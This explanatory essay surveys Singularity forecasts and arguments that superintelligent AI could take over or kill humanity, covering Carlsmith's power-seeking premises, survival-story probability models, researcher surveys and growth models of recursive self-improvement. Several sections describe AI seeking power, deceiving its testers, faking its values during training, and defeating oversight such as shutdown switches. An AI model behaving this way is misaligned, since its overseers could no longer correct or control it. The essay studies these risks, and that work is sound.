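# Would superintelligent AI end human life or spiritual life? What Singularity predictions and AI takeover arguments assume

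## What is the Singularity, and what has been predicted?

The Singularity is a predicted point in history after which machine intelligence drives change too fast or too deep for people to foresee what follows. The idea goes back to the 1950s. In most versions the cause is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains. The best-known forecasts place its arrival before 2050. Many people who take the prediction seriously conclude that such machines would seize power or kill everyone. Others reply that a superintelligence would have no motive to do either, and that human life, including religious and spiritual life, would go on.

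### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from a conversation about accelerating technology between the mathematician John von Neumann and his colleague Stanisław Ulam, who recalled it in a 1958 tribute (cited in the newsletter Telling the Future). Von Neumann thought humanity seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity", after which life could not go on in any familiar form. In Ulam's account, he gave no date, and he may not have had thinking machines in mind. Vinge (1993), whose paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* made the idea famous, read him as talking about ordinary technical progress.

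The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intellect far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

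Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote his paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar predictions for decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

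Vinge's main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware. He used an analogy to explain why the event would matter so much. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such experiments far faster still would be as big a break with the human past as humans were with the animal past. People would have to discard their models of how the world works, so he thought "singularity" was a fair name.

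Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity never came. At a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence, most participants thought that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, and that the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion). If the minority was right, Vinge expected that no machine would ever "wake up". In that case he also expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work, but it did not level off.

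He was gloomy about the aftermath. The physical extinction of the human race was one possibility, and perhaps not the scariest, and he invited readers to think about how people treat animals. He also didn't believe that anyone could stop the process, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which outlawed it would only ensure that someone else got there first.

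### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts from the same acceleration but predicts a much happier outcome. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity for 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects people to merge with their technology. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, describes this as a scenario in which our descendants overcome disease, ageing and hunger and become superintelligent themselves. Kurzweil also regards the process as spiritual.

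Kurzweil and Vinge disagree about more than whether to be optimistic. If people become the superintelligence, it is slightly odd to ask whether it would spare them, since they would be asking about themselves. But the question still applies to anyone who refused to merge or couldn't afford to, who would still live alongside minds far beyond their own. And if free-standing machines surpass people before anyone has merged with a machine, the future Kurzweil predicts would never happen.

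Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, intimate links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from scratch, and he recommended research on teams of people and machines. So far, standalone AI programs have advanced faster than any technology for enhancing the brain.

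### Three ingredients and two endings

Amnon Eden, who wrote for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, spent years examining whether all these writers meant the same thing by "the Singularity". He concluded that careful accounts share three elements.

Acceleration means that some quantity grows at an increasing rate, though authors disagree about which one. Good meant intelligence, Kurzweil uses the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, and others track economic output. Discontinuity means a turning point that people cannot see past. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from within which no light escapes. Some authors expect the turning point to last hours, others decades. Eden takes superintelligence to mean minds so far above ours that an IQ score would no longer measure anything.

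People accept and reject these three ingredients separately. As Vinge reads it, von Neumann's remark includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but he denies the discontinuity. He argues that, on a cosmic scale, there is no reason to think this step more important than earlier leaps in complexity. Someone who calls the Singularity nonsense may be rejecting all three ingredients or just one. The difference matters because superintelligence could be dangerous even without a sudden break.

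Eden adds that "Singularity" covers two opposite outcomes. Either software surpasses people and becomes one of the greatest threats to their existence, or people transcend their own limits. He blames this ambiguity for endless confusion in the public debate. For example, a reader of Kurzweil and a reader of Vinge can both say that the Singularity is coming and mean nearly opposite things.

### Superintelligence, and the US government's new name for AI

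The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 1998 paper, which the Greek outlet Reporter.gr quotes in *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία*, he described an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in almost every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats people only at arithmetic. Vinge also distinguished a mind that merely thinks faster than a human ("weak superhumanity") from one that thinks better ("strong superhumanity"). He doubted that a dog's mind run at enormous speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

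The US government has used the word "superintelligence" differently since September 2026, when President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would start calling artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". On 29 September he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI".

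The order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives that people set. This is broad enough that it would include a program that suggests films. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

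Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX adopted the new term on their autumn earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI", Tom's Guide reported in *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. On 28 November Trump claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

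An earlier Tom's Guide article, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*, explains that a government report on the risks of "super intelligence" might concern ChatGPT, more autonomous AI agents, or a hypothetical system more intelligent than any human. This ambiguity can make the question of whether superintelligence would end human life look settled when it isn't. If the term includes today's chatbots, then superintelligence has already arrived without killing everyone, but that is no evidence of whether superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be safe.

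### How near people think it is

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859 as a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and therefore about how the prime numbers are distributed.

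The proof is sound, as far as anyone can tell. Alpöge published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Several separate checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proven unable to accept a false one. But in December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, in the view of the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, no human yet fully understands the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether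 to pay Alpöge its million-dollar prize.

Two days after the release, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, declared in a long post on X that "Superintelligence is arriving." He called the Riemann Hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem humanity has ever devised. If AI can help to solve it, he reasoned, then raw intelligence no longer holds the models back, and the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Wang had seen similar gaps close before. In December 2024 a model began to master a hard school mathematics competition, and over the next two years AI also became good at coding and cybersecurity. He argued that AI research demands much less intellect than the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI could soon do that research and improve itself repeatedly, a process called recursive self-improvement.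 He found it hard to imagine people keeping control if nothing constrained this process.

The argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to everything else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't generalise far beyond abstract domains like maths and coding. Models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can also check mathematical proofs impartially, and nothing comparable exists for running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. Wang's own list of gaps includes experimentation, which makes up a good part of AI research. Claude also had human help, as Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Their collaboration looks rather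 like the human-machine teams that Vinge recommended.

Still, some forecasts of slower progress have proved wrong in the past year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Understanding AI also notes that superforecasters, people with strong records at prediction, had put the chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026 at 10%. Errors this large are a reason to be wary of confident predictions that superintelligence will come late, but they don't show that it will come early.

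Opinions at the end of 2026 range from the view that superintelligence has arrived to the view that it isn't coming. On the day of Wang's post, Musk wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Musk is one of the executives who now use "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so it's hard to say how much he was claiming. Wang thinks that choices made over the next year will have great consequences. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose warning Common Dreams reported, has given Congress "maybe a year" to act, but that is not a prediction of when superintelligence will arrive. The period Vinge predicted ends in 2030, and Kurzweil's date is still nearly two decades away. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, also in Common Dreams, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming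 and worries about the people who control the software.

Vinge held that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Wang disagreed on this point and dismissed talk of inevitability as lazy thinking. In a follow-up that appears in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", but he did not say that Meta would stop.

### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

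People fear several different outcomes from superintelligence, and an argument against one may not apply to the others. An AI takeover means AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. Disempowerment means people lose the ability to steer their own future, whether or not they survive. Extinction is the death of all humans.

A takeover would disempower people by definition, but people might also disempower themselves without one, by willingly giving their decisions away one at a time because the machines decide better. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Wang as writing that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and he seems to have had something like this in mind. A takeover also doesn't have to end in extinction. Chimpanzees lost control of their future to a more intelligent species long ago,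 and they still exist. Extinction could even come without a takeover, if people used AI to design a weapon that killed everyone.

The reassuring view therefore claims that a superintelligence would not kill humanity, would not dominate it, and would leave people free to pursue spiritual life, meaning worship, contemplation, religious community and the search for ultimate meaning. Its defenders tend to support all three claims with a single premise, that such a mind would have no motive to do harm. But some of these claims could be true and others false. A superintelligence might spare every human being and still make all the important decisions. Spiritual life could survive under domination, since religious communities have outlasted many hostile rulers. It could also decline even if nobody forbade it, if people began to take their deepest questions to a machine.

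## What must be true for AI to take over and kill everyone?

The shortest version of the argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject at least one of them. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call an account of how a premise fails a "survival story", and they sort these stories by which premise fails.

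"Destroy" here covers extinction, but also a collapse of the human population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover AI systems that rule humanity politically but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, so some AI takeovers count as survival. "Extremely powerful" means powerful enough to destroy humanity in this sense, which might not take superintelligence. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, in charge of much of the economy and the world's weapons, could be enough. The period in question is the next few thousand years, far longer than most people have in mind when they ask whether AI will kill everyone.

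### Four ways to survive

Humanity might survive because nobody manages to build such systems. Perhaps intelligence is a bundle of separate skills rather than a single quantity that can keep rising, or language models can't learn to plan no matter how large they are. Cappelen and colleagues reply that doubts about current methods matter more for the next few decades than for the next few thousand years.

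Humanity might also ban AI research. A ban could cover only systems more powerful than today's, all machine learning, or even programming languages. The agreements against chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning are hopeful precedents. But governments would first have to agree that AI threatens everyone's existence, perhaps after an AI accident, and then overcome the rivalry that made Vinge think a ban would fail.

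If neither of these happens, people must hope for alignment, meaning that the AI systems' own goals keep them from destroying humanity. The main worry is that people and the systems would come into conflict over scarce resources and over people's efforts to control the systems. In a later exchange with critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that conflict doesn't have to end in destruction.

The last defence is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that plans to destroy them. Every method depends on something that can fail, such as an inattentive supervisor, a faulty shutdown switch or an AI lie detector that misses a lie. Small risks add up over thousands of years. If oversight had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand years would be about 63%. AI could help improve the safety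 tools, but new dangers would still sometimes outpace them. Once developers have a perfectly safe system, they will also be tempted to build a more powerful one.

A few outcomes don't fit neatly into any of the four. God might intervene, which the paper treats as a special case of oversight. People might merge with their machines, as Kurzweil expects, though it isn't obvious that this would count as humanity surviving, since we don't usually say that early hominids survived by turning into us. Several AI systems might also restrain one another.

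### Grace's three steps and Carlsmith's six

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the argument down differently. ("X-risk" means existential risk, or a risk to humanity's whole long-term future.) Her version assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI. It then claims that such systems would probably be goal-directed, because people will pay for machines that pursue objectives and because training may produce them anyway. Their goals would probably be so bad that achieving them would make the future worth about as little as an empty universe, since nobody knows how to specify good goals or how to give a machine any particular goal. The systems could also take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating resources.

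Katja Grace wrote out this argument to find weaknesses in it. One is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves one fixed measure of value, would usually have a reason to control everything that could affect its goal. A real system can push towards an outcome without being close to a perfect maximiser. Grace imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast and plan, but they don't invent technology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they aren't built to behave that way. If maximisers are as hard to use safely as the argument requires, customers have a reason to buy less goal-directed systems.

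Her other main objection is that an AI system's goals don't have to match ours perfectly. People's values also differ from one another, and the question is how close the match needs to be. She compares learning values to learning faces. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but a program that has learned from many photographs almost never does. An AI system that learned human values from examples might likewise pick up all the essential parts. She acknowledges that this fails if a system understands that it is in training and only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real goals could then be almost anything.

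*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed reconstruction of the AI takeover argument. Carlsmith considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. His argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion or on one system coming to dominate the world, so someone who rejects the whole Singularity story still has to answer it.

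He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some systems in use will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
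5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying these gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

The third and fifth premises, each at 40%, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and he thought fear of lawsuits and regulation would make companies reluctant to release a system they weren't sure about. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is far from the end of human control. People might respond with product recalls, new laws and treaties.

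Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact figure. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and trying low and high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His original estimate also reflected considerable doubt about whether anyone would be able to build these systems, or want to. Someone who now regards those first two premises as settled would get about 10% from the remaining four, even if they were no more pessimistic about alignment than Carlsmith was in 2021.

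### Yudkowsky and Soares's shorter argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

They argue that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will want. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence might likewise want strange things its makers never intended. It would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and it would win any fight over those resources.

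Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would defeat humanity, though they don't claim to know how. Similarly, an amateur playing a top chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict the program's moves. They add that engineers normally learn from failures, but the first failure of a system able to kill everyone might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Safety methods developed on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a stronger one. They therefore want an international halt to developing more powerful AI.

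Of the survival stories, Yudkowsky and Soares rule out alignment and oversight, at least with current methods, and place their hope in a ban. The chess analogy shows why they don't describe one particular disaster in detail, but it assumes that the machine is a vastly stronger player and that the game is winner-takes-all. Both assumptions need an argument. Carlsmith lists things that could hold back a power-seeking system. It might need computing hardware, money, laboratories and slow physical experiments, and it might have to hide all of this from people looking for it. A system that outperforms any individual could still lose to large organisations with good technology, including AI systems on their side.

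### How the framing moves the number

Cappelen and colleagues also use the four survival stories to calculate p(doom), a person's probability that AI will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. They treat the stories as layers of defence. Humanity survives if any layer works, so the chance of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They calculate this for several imaginary people, whose estimates of how likely each layer is to work appear below.

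| Outlook | Technical barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist, for example, gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, which makes the pessimist's chance of destruction 6,561 times higher. The method shows how much confidence a low estimate requires, but it can't settle what the risk is, because the result varies so much with the inputs. Suppose you are 80% sure that technical barriers or a ban will stop dangerous systems from ever existing. To estimate the total risk at below 5%, you also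 have to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work if such systems did exist. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's numbers are unreasonable, and that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%".

Like Carlsmith's calculation, this one multiplies the probabilities of the steps that lead to disaster, with each failed defence counting as a step. They differ in which claims people can be sceptical about. Suppose someone cautious gives any speculative claim about the future only a 30% chance of being true. If you ask them about four steps to disaster, their answers multiply to 0.8%. If you ask them about four survival stories, they will give each a 70% chance of failing, and those answers multiply to 24%, which is about thirty times higher even though they were equally cautious both times.

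Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the survival stories as reversing the usual reasoning. In debates, people normally assume that humanity survives and ask what might go wrong, whereas here they assume that powerful AI destroys humanity and ask what might save it. Neither starting point is obviously right. A sceptic can fairly say that predicting human extinction requires more support than predicting survival, but survival also depends on something in particular happening.

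Separate routes to disaster raise the overall probability further. If there were five independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 41%. Carlsmith counted only disasters that involve misaligned, power-seeking AI, and left out those caused by people who deliberately use AI to do terrible things.

The philosopher Leonard Dung sensibly concludes that a list of survival stories gives an upper bound on the risk, because it probably leaves some out, while a chain of premises gives a lower bound, because it leaves out other ways for disaster to happen. His example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the others. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth layer, though they doubt that they have missed much else. If this layer had an even chance of working when the others failed, it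 would halve every figure in the last column of the table. Both bounds are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them.

### When one step affects another

Multiplying probabilities works only if each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened, and people find it hard to estimate them that way. Suppose alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 25% if the failures are independent, but 50% if they always happen together. A system that has learned to deceive its testers could defeat both at once. Cappelen and colleagues note that an AI system in conflict with humanity would be harder both to align and to oversee.

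Yudkowsky called a related mistake the "multiple stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a modest probability and ends up with a tiny overall probability. To check for this, Carlsmith redid his calculation with three premises, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%, which again makes about 5%. He admitted that this wasn't much of a check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that presenting an argument in fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

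One step can also make a later one less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into a response that prevents anything worse. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety tool that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, so no government bans anything, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. If the tool had failed in 2030, the city's destruction might have led to a ban. This is an uncomfortable result for people who work on preventing accidents, though the philosophers don't recommend causing accidents.

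### From takeover to extinction

Neither calculation gives the probability that everyone dies. Carlsmith's fifth premise ends with humanity disempowered, and his sixth is about whether disempowerment would ruin the value of the future, which could happen with billions of people still alive. The figures in the table include outcomes in which people survive without real autonomy.

The argument for extinction also assumes that AI systems would kill everyone after taking power. The probabilities Carlsmith gives for his first five premises multiply to a 5.4% chance of takeover. If half of such takeovers ended in extinction, the chance of extinction by this route would be 2.7%, and if one in ten did, it would be about 0.5%. People disagree widely about what share of takeovers would end in extinction.

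Carlsmith gives reasons both for and against expecting an AI takeover to kill people. An AI system could kill people without hating them, because killing them could be useful if they threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. But a system could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. And developers might train out any willingness to harm people directly but fail to train out the pursuit of power. In that case, the argument that AI would kill everyone would fail even though the argument for takeover was correct.

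### What researchers and laboratory staff think

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the coming century, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022).

Grace has also led four rounds of a large survey of AI researchers for the group AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as the group's *FAQ* explains. AI Impacts ran the most recent round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after the group removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained in the analysis.

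The main question was how likely future AI progress was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave much higher figures. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

With a response rate of 10%, worried researchers may be over-represented. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. The wording of the questions also affects the answers. Respondents to the same survey gave 2042 as the date for an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. These sound like nearly the same event, so it would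 be rash to treat the answers about extinction as precise.

The researchers are also very divided. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of an earlier set of 1,321 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Language models asked the question in that study mostly answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their agreement adds little independent evidence, since the models learned from what people had written.

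In September 2026, several AI researchers warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

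After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former AI lab employees. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high". According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts and says they aren't a representative sample. Safety team members are over-represented, and people tend to join those teams because they are already worried.

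Hubinger's 10% estimate is for extinction within ten years, while the survey's 10% also includes disempowerment and has no deadline, so Hubinger is considerably more pessimistic than the median researcher. Estimates for smaller disasters are much higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

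All of these people are reporting judgements, and nobody has a record of past AI takeovers to check them against. The surveys are good evidence that more than a few eccentrics worry about extinction, but much weaker evidence that the true probability is near 10%.

### Which premises divide people

People who disagree about extinction mostly accept the same facts about today's AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, where many leading AI researchers have given long interviews. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and compared the optimistic ones with the pessimistic ones. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, and the disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Differences in values played little part. The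 method is limited because guests often leave premises unspoken and the language models had to fill them in, but two people checked the results for thirty speakers.

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what the technology can do now. LeCun expects each new danger to bring a countermeasure. If an AI system tries to manipulate you, he predicts, your own AI assistant will be at least as smart and will block it like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so fast that nobody keeps a decisive lead. This is close to Dung's world of many AI systems that restrain one another.

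Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while the system rewrote itself. He also thinks people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction.

LeCun's countermeasures would take time to develop, and Yampolskiy's demand for perfection makes sense only if people couldn't recover from the first serious failure. Much of their dispute therefore depends on how quickly AI becomes more capable and whether people could still correct their mistakes when it does.

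## Would AI improve itself faster than people could respond?

An AI system that tried to seize power would have to beat everyone who tried to stop it, including people with AI systems nearly as good. Takeover stories therefore usually have one system, or the group that controls it, pull far ahead before anyone else reacts. In the best-known version, from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI that is good at AI research improves itself repeatedly. In the fastest scenarios, it becomes superintelligent within days or even minutes, and it could then gain control of the world.

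Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an AI to gain a sudden lead, and neither does a scenario in which millions of AI systems turn against people after companies and armies have come to depend on them. An AI might not even need to discover anything if somebody had already built a machine capable of catastrophe and protected it with little more than a permission check. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, calls this a "disaster waiting to happen". Even without an intelligence explosion, then, some of the danger would remain, but people would be much more likely to get a warning.

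### Good's argument, step by step

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives the most careful version of I. J. Good's argument. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the best human as the best human is beyond a mouse. The argument is short:

1. There will be AI, before long.
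2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step assumes that no war, loss of interest, deliberate ban or other obstacle gets in the way. The timescales are generous, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. The second premise holds only if people can keep improving the method they use to create AI. Machine learning is probably such a method, unlike ordinary reproduction, where getting better at the process doesn't produce more intelligent children.

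The third premise depends on Good's loop, in which each machine designs a better one. To conclude that the loop would reach AI++, Chalmers has to assume that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls a proportionality thesis.

A lot depends on that word "proportionate". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the hundredth is almost 14,000 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even if the machines go on improving themselves forever.

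### A model of runaway growth

A simple model makes the condition exact. Let A be AI ability, meaning roughly the amount of useful research AI systems can do. Suppose computing power and human staff stay fixed, and A's growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). The number r measures the returns to research done by AI. More capable systems do more research, but the remaining problems are harder, and r combines both effects. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and ability doubles at regular intervals.

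In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.5 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years |

With r = 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the model predicts infinite ability after 7.7 years. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point, and the practical question is how much ability AI gains before it does. With r = 0.7, ability also grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

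The table also shows that runaway growth can be slow at first. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, governments would have nearly six years before the thousandfold gain. If the first doubling took a month, they would have less than six months. Whether people could respond in time therefore depends on the starting speed as well as on r.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that machines might approach human intelligence. He denies that anyone has shown they would then become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent at an accelerating rate. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs more support than a few suggestive considerations.

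Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in vastly more money and labour as its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem as human ones, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who was looking.

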